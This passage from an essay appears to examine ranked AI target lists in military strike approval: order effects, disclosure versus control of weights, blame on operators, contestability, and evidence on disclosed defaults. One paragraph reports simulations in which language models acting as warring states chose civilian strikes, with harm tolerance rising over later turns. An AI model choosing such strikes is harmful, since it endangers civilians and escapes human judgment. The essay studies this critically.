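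Disclosure gives a person a fact on one occasion, whereas watchfulness lets her use what she knows in new settings. For example, a fake pothole painted on a road to slow traffic fools a driver the first time, but she recognises it the next. A watchful person may notice a nudge because it goes against a strong preference, so that something feels wrong, or because she recognises a technique she has met before.

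They want people to be able to switch to close attention when a nudge leads somewhere they do not want to go, without being on guard all the time. Constant vigilance would take extensive training, and it might not work, since one study they cite found that even careful thinkers remained susceptible to framing, meaning the way a choice is worded. It would also waste attention, because one benefit of a good nudge is that it lets people make minor choices with little thought. To switch when it matters, citizens need a basic education in how nudges work, a public register of the nudges in use, democratic debate about their aims, and enough experts to raise the alarm.

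An army could train approvers about order effects and log every change to the weights and thresholds. Expert watchdogs could do more by comparing approval rates by position across hundreds of lists, which could reveal an effect that no single approver can see in her own choices.

The approver's own part is harder. Occasional attention works for citizens because something alerts them, but every target list has a first place, so seeing a target ranked first doesn't alert the approver. She also doesn't object to the ranking's purpose, since she too wants to find the most important targets. To catch the influence, she would have to be on guard at every approval, a standard Ivanković and Engelen reject as too demanding for citizens.

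This would also take time. An approver who spent three minutes on each candidate, like the analyst in Airwars's fictional story, would review 20 an hour. If she spent another minute on each, asking whether she would approve the same target if it were lower on the list, she would review only 15. A headquarters that bought the software for speed might not accept the slower pace. Ivanković and Engelen themselves cite research showing that people short of time concentrate on the urgent task and make more mistakes elsewhere.

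Approvers may also lack the feedback that teaches drivers. The driver finds out that the pothole was paint as soon as she passes it, but an approver never learns that she would have refused A if it had been ranked third, so repetition could make her faster without making her more watchful. Ivanković and Engelen add that for weighty decisions, such as buying a house, it does not seem acceptable for someone to fall for a hidden nudge even once. A strike is weightier than a house purchase, so an army can hardly let its approvers learn by falling for the list's order.

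### If approvals still follow the order

The central argument against disclosure applies the test of dependence, which is whether an approval would change if only the order did:

1. An approval fails the test to the extent that it follows the target's position beyond what the position conveys about the target.
2. After disclosure, approvals follow position as strongly as before.
3. The test therefore gives the same verdict after disclosure as before it.

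Someone who thinks a choice is one's own if one stands by it could challenge the claim about dependence. An officer who learns how the list swayed her and still stands by her approval meets that standard, perhaps for the first time, and the argument does not show otherwise. But her endorsement concerns only her relation to her own choice. It does nothing for the people in the building, who have an interest in whether the strike depended on evidence or on the layout of a screen.

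Whether approvals still follow position is an empirical question. Experiments on defaults lend some support to the claim that they do, but the size of the effect may differ for a ranked list. Even a retained share of 1 would show only what approvers did after disclosure, and some of them may have been able to do otherwise. De Marco and Douglas themselves doubt that a nudge's success is a good measure of how hard it is to resist. An officer who could easily set the order aside but doesn't bother still has the power to resist it. That is a problem for the view that she lacks the power, but her approvals still fail the test of dependence.

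The best reply is that the same pattern of approvals can have a different cause after disclosure. Before disclosure, a target's position in the ranking swayed the officer without her noticing. Afterwards, she may knowingly let the ranking decide between targets she considers equal, as she might toss a coin. If she would stop doing this as soon as the evidence favoured one target, she is still responding to reasons.

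The reply succeeds in some cases. Suppose an officer has one aircraft and two targets, and she has judged each target lawful and worth attacking. If she has no reason to prefer either, taking the one listed first is no worse than tossing a coin. The reply also succeeds when the order carries information she lacks. A ranking may draw on intercepted calls that she is not cleared to see, and if she has good reason to trust the ranking, a target's first place is evidence about that target. The test of dependence already allows for that.

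But targets with nearly equal totals may not be nearly equal by the officer's own standards. A and B have widely different confidence scores, and their totals are close only under the designer's weights. An officer who cares more about avoiding mistaken strikes would rate them far apart. To find out whether they are equal by her standards, she has to do the weighing that the ranking was supposed to do for her. The informational defence also fails if she can already see the totals, because first place then adds no information, and treating it as a further reason counts the same evidence twice.

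A ranking can break a tie only when an officer is choosing among several targets, and most approvals are a yes or no about a single target. If the evidence for and against striking target A is evenly balanced, that doubt is a reason to hold off. An officer who approves the strike because A is at the top of the list has let the ranking determine whether to attack at all.

Another difficulty is that an officer who always follows the list will settle every close call in favour of the kind of target the weights favour. If she tossed a fair coin in 100 close calls, she would pick A's kind of target about half the time. If she followed the list with its original weights, she would pick high value and low confidence over low value and high confidence all 100 times. She could defend each choice as a harmless tie-break, but together they amount to a policy that she never chose.

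An experiment could check whether approvers use the order only to break ties. Researchers could ask them to mark the pairs of targets they consider equal before showing them any ranking. If they only break ties, first place should affect their choices only in the pairs they marked. If it also sways them on pairs they thought unequal, the reply fails for those approvals.

### Blame without power

Disclosure can also change who takes the blame for a wrongful strike. An approver who received a warning about the list's influence can no longer plead ignorance, even if the warning gave her no way to act on it.

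In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes how people can blame the human operator of an automated system for failures over which the operator had little control. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

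One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained out through it. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the remaining pumps. Managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters that started the accident, but two weeks later the *Los Angeles Times* blamed "human error" in a headline.

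Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose faulty software gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. The operators at Three Mile Island knew that something was wrong but did not have enough information or authority to correct it.

An approver who doesn't know about order effects is more like the Therac-25 technicians, and telling her about these effects without letting her change anything makes her more like the plant operators. The comparison is only suggestive, though. The Therac-25 overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already faulted the manufacturer, and that delay may explain the difference just as well as the technicians' ignorance does. Elish also writes about public perceptions,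 mainly in the United States, and doesn't address legal liability.

Other work supports the link between knowledge and blame. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites research in which people held occupants of fully automated cars, who had no direct control, responsible partly because they expected the occupants to foresee harm. A warning about order effects makes harm easier to foresee. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) gives a formal analysis in which an operator has no causal responsibility when an automated alert is so much more accurate than she is that she should always obey it, because she adds nothing of her own. Others may still hold her fully responsible in law.

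Experimental evidence for the idea of a crumple zone is mixed. In the three studies in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), people gave machine drivers substantial blame, often as much as they gave human drivers in similar roles. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes research that points both ways, depending on the comparison. These findings mostly concern cars and give no direct evidence about a military inquiry, whose members might have their own reasons to blame an officer or protect her.

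Another criticism is that operators bear more than the blame. An article on AIhub argues that they also continually do the corrective work that prevents most failures, while the AI gets the credit for the resulting reliability. Watching for the list's influence is work of this kind. If an approver catches that influence nine times, the ranking looks sound, and if she misses it the tenth time, the record shows that someone had warned her.

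Disclosure may not always move blame towards the approver. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that how much people blamed developers depended partly on how much control they thought developers had over an AI system's decision. If an inquiry saw the weights and learned that moving 0.1 from value to confidence would have put A third, it might well look harder at whoever set the weights. Disclosure to an inquiry can expose the designer's part in a strike, whereas a warning shown only to the approver mainly adds to what she should have known.

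In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), whether it is fair to blame an operator depends on whether she could reasonably have done what her role demanded. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) gives the example of an operator who is blamed for approving a triage category she had no means to check. A warned approver is in much the same position if she cannot take more time over a file or see it without its rank. To blame her fairly, an inquiry would have to show what she could have done with the warning.

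## The case that control lies in setting or changing the ranking

An approver could do more with a warning if the software let her act on it. Some writers therefore consider information the wrong remedy, or only half of one, but they disagree about who should control the ranking. Some would give control to the approver, who becomes the author of the choice if she can re-sort the list, change its weights, see it unordered, see what it left out and refuse without penalty. Others regard the commander who chose the criteria as the author. On that view, the approver applies the commander's policy, and disclosure mainly helps an auditor check it afterwards.

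### From explanation to challenge

Understanding a system is different from being able to challenge it. In interviews for *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a paper on AI in the public sector, participants linked explainability to knowing how a system works and which reasons and people govern its use. Contestability means being able to dispute the system's decisions, whether in court, through a mediator or through the design of the system itself.

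Disclosure still matters because, according to Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, people need notice to contest a decision, and they must be able to understand that notice and act on it. An approver can easily understand "value counts for 0.5". But if she thinks that weight is too high, she can only refuse targets one at a time.

In *Shaping Our Tools*, Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli (2019) apply the idea to professionals, who are more like approvers than loan applicants are. They see significant limits to transparency in fields such as medicine and law, and want designers to make systems contestable instead. They also want rules that keep professionals engaging critically with a system over time. Unless somebody reviews the weights, an officer might have to correct the same distortion in her list every night.

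*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) gives the most exact account of what a successful challenge requires. Suppose a rejected loan applicant learns from an explanation that asking for more money would have improved her chances. Even if she is right that this is absurd, it shows only that the model is wrong about some cases like hers, as most models are. The bank may still have been right to refuse her. Similarly, an approver may find the ranking logic odd, but that doesn't show that target A is a mistake.

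They identify three kinds of evidence that would justify reversing a decision. The first is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose developers could have trained ten such models on the same data, and seven would flag a man while three would not. The chance that the evidence doesn't warrant the flag is then roughly at least 0.3, assuming that the data about him are correct and that nobody has a good reason to prefer the chosen model. The second is a wrong input, which people could look for if they had "what-if" access, the ability to enter different values and see what the model does. The third is evidence that the model never considered, such as a report this morning that a command post has moved out.

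What-if access would help with stale records, which disclosing the weights can't reveal. If the officer suspects that B's confidence score of 9 rests on an old record, she can enter 5 instead, and B's total under the original weights drops from 6.7 to 5.5, which puts it last. She can then see how much her doubt affects the ranking and ask an analyst to check the record before she decides. But the tool gives her no reason to suspect the record in the first place.

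Freiesleben and colleagues, however, were concerned with the person a decision affects, such as a loan applicant. She knows her own salary better than the bank does, so she can spot a wrong entry. The people who could best correct the record on a building are often the people inside it, and nobody asks them. Disputing a decision is even harder when a person has the final say. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that anyone disputing such a decision must also understand how that person used the recommendation, since her own discretion may have made up for its flaws. Controls for the approver do not give the people she might strike a way to object.

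### What the approver would have to be able to do

The simplest form of control is to add a fact. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) describes a system that lays out its reasoning as arguments for and against. If a physician adds that the patient has a condition ruling out the recommended treatment, the system updates its reasoning and may reverse its advice. Similarly, an officer who knows that a building has changed hands could add that fact, which might change the target's score.

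Changing the weights does more than refusing a target, because it corrects every score at once. It can also bring in candidates that the officer would never have seen. If she moves a tenth of the weight from value to confidence, D rises above the threshold, which refusing A would not have achieved. Since the change also hides A, she needs to see the candidates below the threshold too.

Letting an approver change the weights does not remove her tendency to favour the top candidate, because the re-weighted list still puts one candidate first. To counter this, the software could show the candidates in random order, without total scores, until she has recorded a view on each. This works for four candidates, but with four hundred she needs some kind of ranking to decide where to start.

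The officer also has to be able to say no. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) ask that authorised personnel be able to reject or override a model's output without breaking the workflow. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) proposes that a system that receives a challenge either revise its recommendation or state what further evidence would change it, and that any remaining disagreement be recorded in the output. If the officer turned down A, the next person to open the file would see that she had, and why.

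The way a headquarters measures performance can undo this control. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a decision aid for the Brazilian armed forces that requires human approval before any recommendation affects a weapon system. But its proposed evaluation counts the rate at which people override the system, along with the time they take to approve, as "human-oversight cost". Counting refusals this way gives officers a reason to refuse less. Overrides could equally be a sign that oversight is working, since a rate of zero might mean that the software is perfect or that nobody is reading the files.

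Challenging a system also takes work. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins*, on people who dispute decisions about public services, reports that doing so was burdensome and that applicants might not succeed without support. Requiring administrators to ask about a person's circumstances before refusing helped prevent wrong denials. A targeting system could similarly require an analyst to supply the best evidence against selecting a target before it reaches the approver, so that she doesn't have to look for it.

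### Green's critique of human oversight

Giving people more power over a machine's output doesn't ensure that they use it well. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee such software and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Second, the policies make faulty software look acceptable, because a human check seems to have dealt with its faults. Vendors and agencies can then escape accountability, and the blame shifts to frontline operators.

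Green's point that people often override algorithms in harmful ways matters most for editable rankings. A high override rate doesn't prove good judgment, and an officer who can change the weights may do so because of a hunch, a grudge or a recent mistake.

As a remedy, he would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to support any proposed form of human oversight with empirical evidence. The public would then review and approve the justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

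Part of the critique may not apply to officers who change the weights. Deciding what ought to count is a different task from spotting a wrong score, and an officer who is bad at spotting wrong scores could still know that a doubtful identification should weigh more heavily. This is only a conjecture, and by Green's standard a headquarters would need to test it. It could give officers staged cases in which the true identity of each target is known, let half the officers change the weights, and compare how many wrong strikes each group approves. If the officers who could change the weights did no better, the controls would be giving them more say over the ranking without making the people under the strikes any safer.

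Secrecy makes the democratic half of his remedy harder to apply to targeting, but a legislative committee with clearance could still ask for the evidence, even if the public never saw the weights.

### The commander as author

Military commanders have long set priorities that subordinates apply to cases the commanders never see. Braga and colleagues propose a system, not yet built, that would follow this pattern. It would prioritise targets by criteria the command defines beforehand, such as how critical a target is, how long the opportunity lasts and which assets are available. It would give each recommendation a justification traceable to its sources and log every instruction for later audit.

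If the criteria are the commander's, perhaps the decision is too. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) provides the philosophical support for this view. Diplomats debating autonomous weapons had called for "meaningful human control" without defining it exactly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based their account of it on Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility, the source of the dependence test. They argue that having a person present is not enough, since her whole task may be to push a button when a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

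Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. Suppose a commander wants to avoid striking a building with children in it. A system that tracks would report children if they were there, would not report them if they weren't, and would change its behaviour if the commander's reasons changed. A system can give the right answer without tracking. One program told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. A ranking that scores buildings highly because they resemble old targets could make the same kind of mistake.

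A target list can therefore fail on tracking in two ways: the weights may not reflect what the commander cares about, or the scores may be inaccurate. If a commander wants to avoid mistaken strikes but the list ranks A first despite its confidence score of 4, the problem is with the weights. The stale record behind B's score would be a factual problem, which changing the weights would not fix.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the relevant reasons to belong to a designer, a policy-maker or a legislator instead of the approver. So a ranking could be under meaningful human control even if the approver disagreed with every weight in it.

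Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to meet two conditions at the same time. She must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world. She must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects, given her role. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will deal with them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody is in control in this case because no one meets both conditions.

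The commander would need to understand a lot about a ranked list, including how small a change in the weights puts B ahead of A, that the threshold removes candidates without anyone refusing them, and how old the underlying records are. If officers tend to approve whatever comes first, that is also an effect of using the system. The commander therefore needs to be told about order effects even if the approver already has been, because the commander decides to put a ranked list in front of her.

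Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She knows the result will be random, so she can't blame the coin. In the same way, a commander who adopts a ranking knowing its flaws is responsible for what follows, even without making each choice in detail. They also list "strong nudging", with brainwashing and subliminal persuasion, among the influences that can stop a decision from being a person's own. If the order of a list influences an officer that strongly, her approval may be more the commander's decision than her own.

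In a well-known philosophical example, a captain tells Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot and says that if he refuses, all of them will be. The philosopher Frances Kamm traces responsibility for the death to the captain, who set up the choice. An approver likewise chooses from a list that somebody else drew up, but unlike Jim, she can refuse every target on it without setting off a massacre. She keeps her own share of the responsibility even if part of it traces back to the commander.

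Control in this sense doesn't make a strike right. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war, and gets the unlawful attack she wanted, meets both conditions for control, which is what makes her culpable. On this version, disclosure is for the people who will judge her. A useful log would include the weights, the software version, the list as the officer saw it, the candidates below the threshold and the date of each record. An inspector could then rerun the list with other weights to find out whether a strike depended on them, but the log wouldn't help the approver while she was deciding.

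The commander may not have set the criteria either. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon led Wei and Shu to worry about commercial suppliers, which can build their own limits into a model or change it in an update. The ranking may then shift without anyone in the military ordering it. Wei and Shu want the state to control versions, thresholds and logs, and to be able to replace one model with another. Their paper is conceptual and promotes a proprietary design, but their point about updates doesn't depend on that design. A commander who approved the weights in March can't claim to have set the order of a June list produced by a different model.

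### What European platform law asks for

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, combines disclosure and control for a much more ordinary kind of list. It covers recommender systems, the software that selects and orders posts, videos or products for users of online platforms.

A platform's terms and conditions must explain, in plain language, the main parameters of these systems and any options users have to modify or influence them. The explanation must cover at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Where a system has several options for ordering what people see, the platform must also let users select and change their preferred option at any time, using a control they can reach directly and easily from where the ranked material appears. Article 38 adds that very large platforms must offer at least one option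 that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

A targeting system modelled on Article 27 would have to show that value counts most, then confidence, then urgency, and give the reasons for that order. The military principles on traceability don't expressly require those reasons. If headquarters had also prepared a ranking that put confidence first, the officer could use a switch beside the list to change the top target from A to B in a second.

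But Article 27 does not oblige a platform to create a second option, so under a similar rule a headquarters with only one ranking would have to give the officer only an explanation. Where there are several options, users choose among rankings the platform has designed, and the article does not entitle them to set the weights. The platform must put the main parameters in its terms and conditions (the equivalent for an officer would be a manual), but it need not warn users that people favour what comes first. It can also comply even if no user ever changes the ranking, and the preset ranking stays the default until someone does.

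The two settings also differ in whether the person choosing is entitled to follow her own preference. A user may prefer to see her friends' posts first, and she bears most of the consequences if she chooses badly. An officer isn't entitled to prefer one kind of target, because the consequences fall on other people and her commander has a legitimate interest in consistency. Article 27 therefore supports putting a control beside the list, but it can't settle whether the officer or the commander should use it.

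### Three officers and the same four candidates

Suppose three officers see the original list, which scores A at 6.9 and B at 6.7. The first knows the weights but can't change them. The second can change them. The third can't, but her commander chose them and has explained why.

| Officer | Dependence | Endorsement | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the weights | Fails if first place still sways her | She can object to the weights but not act on the objection | Can defend the target, but not the weights |
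| Can alter the weights | Also fails if first place sways her, unless she judges the targets unordered | Passes most easily, since the ranking is hers | Can defend the target and the weights |
| Commander set the weights | Fails to the extent that first place sways her beyond what the commander's priorities justify | Passes if she accepts the commander's priorities | Defends the target, while the commander defends the weights |

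The officer who knows the weights but can't change them may think confidence should count for more. She can refuse A and approve B, which is a real power, but the threshold still keeps D off her list, and the next list will use the same weights. Knowing the weights lets her see that she disagrees with the ranking, but she can only work around it.

The officer who can change the weights gains most on endorsement. If she chose 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 before seeing the list, B ranks first because of a judgment she made and would stand by. She gains less on dependence than it seems, because if she would approve whatever was at the top of a secretly shuffled list, her approval still depends on position. She also still has to read the file to be answerable, since she can't explain to an inquiry what was in the building by saying that her weights put it first.

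When the commander sets the ranking, the tests apply to both the commander and the officer. The officer may properly give the ranking some weight, because it reflects the commander's instruction about what matters. The commander can endorse the criteria and answer for them without knowing anything about A. The risk is that the officer approves A because the commander's criteria put it first, while the commander assumes that the officer would have stopped a target with a confidence score of 4. Each could then give a sensible account of their own part, but neither could explain why approving that building was justified despite the doubt about it.

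### Objections

An approver who can change the weights may keep changing them until the target she already wanted comes first. In the worked example, moving a tenth of the weight put B first, and moving the same tenth from value to urgency instead puts D first, with 6.7 against 6.6 for A and B. So an officer who wants A, B or D can put it first by moving at most a tenth of the weight, and can then cite the ranking in its favour. No set of positive weights puts C first, because any weights that rank it above A also rank it below B.

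A headquarters could guard against this by having officers set their weights before they see any candidates and log a reason for every later change. The software could also show how easily the order changes. If an officer saw that a small change could put any of three targets first, they would have little reason to treat the top one as a verdict. These measures favour having a commander set the weights, because a commander sets them for a whole campaign and is less likely to have a particular building in mind. A commander could still choose criteria to suit a result, such as a high count of targets struck, and that choice would affect every list.

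Learned models may have no weights that anyone could meaningfully set. A model that has learned which patterns of phone calls go with militia membership has no setting for "value". One response is to have such models produce the individual scores and combine those scores with an open formula like the one in the example. The officer or commander can then change how much confidence matters, but not how the model arrived at a confidence score of 9.

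Choosing a model is a way of setting criteria. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which the language models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 acted as states at war and chose targets. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. Drinkall concludes that selecting a model amounts to selecting an acceptable level of legal and moral risk. These models are old by the standards of October 2026, and they acted as agents instead of ranking a list for an officer, so the figures are weak evidence about any fielded system. But they do show that a commander could compare models by their results without understanding how they work.

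This gives the commander much cruder authorship. She can say she chose the model that struck fewer civilians in tests, but not why it ranked one target above another. The choice may not stay fixed either. In Drinkall's simulations, average tolerance for civilian harm, on a scale built for the study, rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A commander who had tested only the early turns would have approved a lower tolerance than she later got. The recommendations in *Challenging the Machine* are stricter. Lawfare holds that nobody should use a technique incompatible with contestability in decisions about individuals, which on its face would rule out an unreadable model that scores people for strikes.

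Editing the ranking also takes time. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports Green's explanation that human overseers fail even at a task like reviewing banned Gmail accounts because they have many cases and a tight schedule. An officer with minutes for each file won't spend them adjusting weights. A commander, however, can adjust them once before the campaign. If that takes an hour and there are 1,000 targets, it comes to 3.6 seconds per target, whereas one extra minute on each file adds up to nearly 17 hours.

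That saving covers only the criteria, and somebody still has to check the facts about each building. The software could help direct those checks by marking the targets whose rank would change with a small shift in the weights or in one doubtful score. In the example, it would mark A, B and D, and not C. But if most lists were as close as this one, it would mark nearly everything, and the officer would be short of time again.

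## Why disclosed defaults keep much of their effect, and what that shows

A warning takes far less time than adjusting weights, so a busy headquarters would probably try one first. Most of the evidence on what warnings achieve comes from experiments on defaults, in which only some people are told that an option has been preselected for them. Many of these experiments test Bovens's claim that nudges "work best in the dark".

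### Medical forms with the answers already ticked

An advance directive is a document in which a person states which treatments she would want if she became too ill to say. In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) asked unpaid volunteers to complete a hypothetical one online. The volunteers were Carnegie Mellon University alumni and *New York Times* readers, about 50 years old on average. Each chose an overall goal: living as long as possible, relieving pain and suffering, or leaving the matter to others. They then made a similar choice for each of five treatments (resuscitation, dialysis, a feeding tube, intensive care and a mechanical ventilator).

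Each participant received, at random, a form favouring comfort or one favouring prolonging life, with the answers already ticked. To change an answer, participants had to tick another option and add their initials. Slides for an earlier talk (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2014, *Warning*) show that the default was also listed first, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of preselection from the effect of position.

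Some participants read a notice about the defaults before they filled in the form, and the others read it afterwards. Everyone then completed the form again with nothing ticked in advance.

The notice said that the research was about defaults, which answers were ticked for each of the two groups, and how to choose something else. In De Marco and Douglas's terms, these are mostly environmental facts. The notice did not say that people tend to keep whatever is ticked, which is the effect fact, though an alert reader could have guessed it. It did say that other participants had the opposite answers ticked, and anyone who understood that had no reason to treat the ticked answers as medical advice.

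### How much of the effect remained

For the overall goal, more than 75 percent of participants in every group chose comfort, and neither the default nor the notice made a detectable difference. The results were different for the five treatments. The table gives the percentage of answers that favoured comfort, averaged over the five.

| When participants read the notice | Form | Comfort ticked | Prolonging life ticked | Gap in points | Retained share |
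|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet | First | 46.9 | 30.2 | 16.7 | (baseline) |
| Before the first form | First | 50.7 | 41.2 | 9.5 | 0.57 |
| After the first form | Second, nothing ticked | 47.3 | 36.3 | 11.0 | 0.66 |
| Before the first form | Second, nothing ticked | 53.8 | 45.4 | 8.4 | 0.50 |

The retained share is the gap between the two groups with a warning divided by the gap without one. It is 9.5/16.7, or 0.57, for an early warning and 11.0/16.7, or 0.66, for a late one. The second form had no default, so the gaps in the last two rows are lasting effects of the first form. If an early warning shrank the invented 20-point gap between first and third place in the same proportion, about 11 points would remain.

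The early warning raised the share of comfort answers by 11.0 points among people whose form favoured prolonging life, but by only 3.8 points among those whose form already favoured comfort. Both groups moved towards the goal that most participants had chosen, so the notice may have worked by reminding people of something they already wanted. An officer looking at two unfamiliar buildings may have no such preference.

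The retained shares vary so much with the method of calculation that either the early or the late warning can look more effective. Counting the answers that favoured prolonging life, instead of those that favoured comfort, gives retained shares of 0.63 for the early warning and 0.85 for the late one. The 2014 slides also contain a statistical model that adjusts for age, religion and other differences between people. In that model, the default's effect on the probability of choosing comfort is 0.36 without a warning, 0.33 with an early one and 0.18 with a late one, which makes the retained shares 0.91 and 0.48.

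The number of participants is also unclear. Loewenstein and colleagues say they recruited 758 of the 4,872 people they contacted, but soon afterwards refer to "the 1,027 people who participated". Carnegie Mellon University's account also gives 758, while the figures in the slides, 216 and 543, add up to 759. The published percentages for the overall goal fit groups of 125, 104, 133 and 124, a total of 486 people, though larger groups might fit too.

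Among people warned early, the default still had a statistically significant effect on the average of the five treatments, but dialysis was the only individual treatment with a significant effect. The article reports no test of whether the 9.5-point gap differs from the 16.7-point gap. With groups as small as 125, the 7.2-point difference between them would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of roughly 7 to 9 points, so the warning could have done nothing or removed nearly the whole effect. The study is good evidence that a default can still have an effect after disclosure, but its estimate of how much remains is imprecise.

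### Privacy, surveys and hot chocolate

Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016), in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, used a fuller disclosure that told people about both the default and its intended effect. In one experiment, 363 students imagined joining a social network and made 20 choices about who could see their information. They shared an average of 6.41 items when sharing was the default and 4.81 when it was not, and disclosure changed neither the amount they shared nor the effect of the default. In another, 429 online workers could complete up to ten extra surveys for two cents each. They completed an average of 9.56 surveys in all when the extra ones were preselected and 7.03 when they were not, and disclosure again had no detectable effect.

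The researchers also gave away hot chocolate at a university. Without disclosure, 100 percent of people took whipped cream when it was the default and 6 percent when it was not. With a sign explaining the default and its purpose, the figures were 90 and 2 percent. The gap fell from 94 points to 88, a retained share of 0.94. Few people care enough about whipped cream to speak up, so a default easily sways them, but the result shows that a full explanation can leave the effect almost unchanged.

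Disclosure did affect how fair people thought the defaults were. So if an army asked its officers whether they liked being told about a preselected target, it might get an encouraging answer but learn nothing about their choices.

Larger sums do not clearly change how well disclosed defaults work. Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018) set a default donation of €8 from a €10 participation fee and concluded that defaults can be transparent and still effective. Their results were less conclusive for the notice describing the default's potential influence, the kind of information an approver would most need.

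At least one experiment is a clear exception. In Gråd, Erlandsson and Tinghög (2021), the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62 to 50 percent when they learned about the default. Michaelsen found that this was the only study of defaults with real stakes in which disclosure reduced compliance. The share of the default's effect that remained after disclosure depends on how many people would have given without a default. If 40 percent would have given, the remaining share would be 10/22, or 0.45. If 20 percent would have given, it would be 30/42, or 0.71.

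Averages can also hide opposite reactions to disclosure. Some people might trust a disclosed default more, while others might resent it as a threat to their freedom and reject it, a response called reactance. Schütze, Spitzer and Wichardt (2025), in *Nudging*, looked for reactance and recorded how long people took to decide. On average, disclosure did not weaken the default, but its effect differed between quick and slow deciders.

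In an experiment reported in Schütze and colleagues' 2023 working paper, 623 participants divided €10 between themselves and an environmental foundation, and the researchers paid out one decision in ten. For some, the amount was preset to give everything away. Some of this group also read a notice that the preset was meant to achieve the largest possible donations. Among the slower half, 13 percent kept the preset without the notice and 30 percent with it. Among the faster half, the figures were 25 and 27 percent. Reactance did play a part, because people prone to it were more likely to abandon the preset the longer they took.

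Here the people who took longer followed the disclosed default more, although more time is often recommended as a remedy for bias. The notice may have reminded them of a cause they supported. A careful officer might react similarly to a note saying that a list puts high-value targets first to shorten the war. But decision time was not randomly assigned, and the notice itself took time to read, so the slow deciders in the two groups may not be comparable. The default was also weak, since the average gift was €4.27 with the undisclosed preset and €4.13 with no preset. Dividing by that 14-cent difference would give a retained share above 5, which means very little.

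### Pooling the experiments

Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, combined 117 comparisons from 23 publications with 15,855 participants. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a slight correction for small samples. A g of 0 means disclosed and undisclosed nudges worked equally well.

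Disclosed nudges were slightly more effective than undisclosed ones at changing behaviour, with a pooled g of 0.12 (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). At that effect size, if 50 people in 100 followed an undisclosed nudge, about 55 would follow the disclosed version. The researchers found no reliable effect of disclosure on people's perceptions or intentions.

Pooled results can mislead if journals prefer striking findings. A small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance, so the small studies that get into print may exaggerate. Bruns and colleagues tried three corrections:

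- The precision-effect test (PET) fits a line relating each study's result to its standard error, then reads off the value the line predicts for a study with no chance error at all. It gave −0.09, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.08.
- A variant called PEESE uses the square of the standard error, so the correction falls mostly on the least precise studies. It gave −0.04, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.06.
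- A selection model estimates how the chance of publication depends on whether a result is significant, then works out what the average would be if every study had appeared. It gave 0.40, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.63.

Two corrections therefore removed the benefit of disclosure, and the other more than tripled it. Selection models usually lower an average, but this one raised it, which Bruns and colleagues attribute to the literature having too few significant results. One possible reason is that researchers in this field welcome a finding that disclosure makes no difference, since it means governments can be open about what they are doing without making it less effective.

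PET and PEESE have their own weakness, because small studies may differ from large ones for reasons other than publication bias. Bruns and colleagues note that several studies used disclosures that explicitly asked people to help the researchers, which produced large positive effects. If those studies were also small, the two methods would correct for the effect of that wording as if it were publication bias.

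Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) raises a related objection to selection models in a dispute about whether nudges work at all. The models in that dispute assume that true effects spread evenly on both sides of their average. If few negative results appear, such a model attributes the shortage to suppression by researchers, when the reason may be that few nudges backfire. The data alone cannot show which explanation is right. The blog post is about nudging in general, but its objection is a good reason not to favour any of the three corrected values.

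The difference was also no longer significant in the studies that included a group with no nudge, where Bruns and colleagues could measure the nudge's effect both with and without disclosure. This doesn't prove the two effects are equal, but it does undercut the claim that disclosure strengthens nudges.

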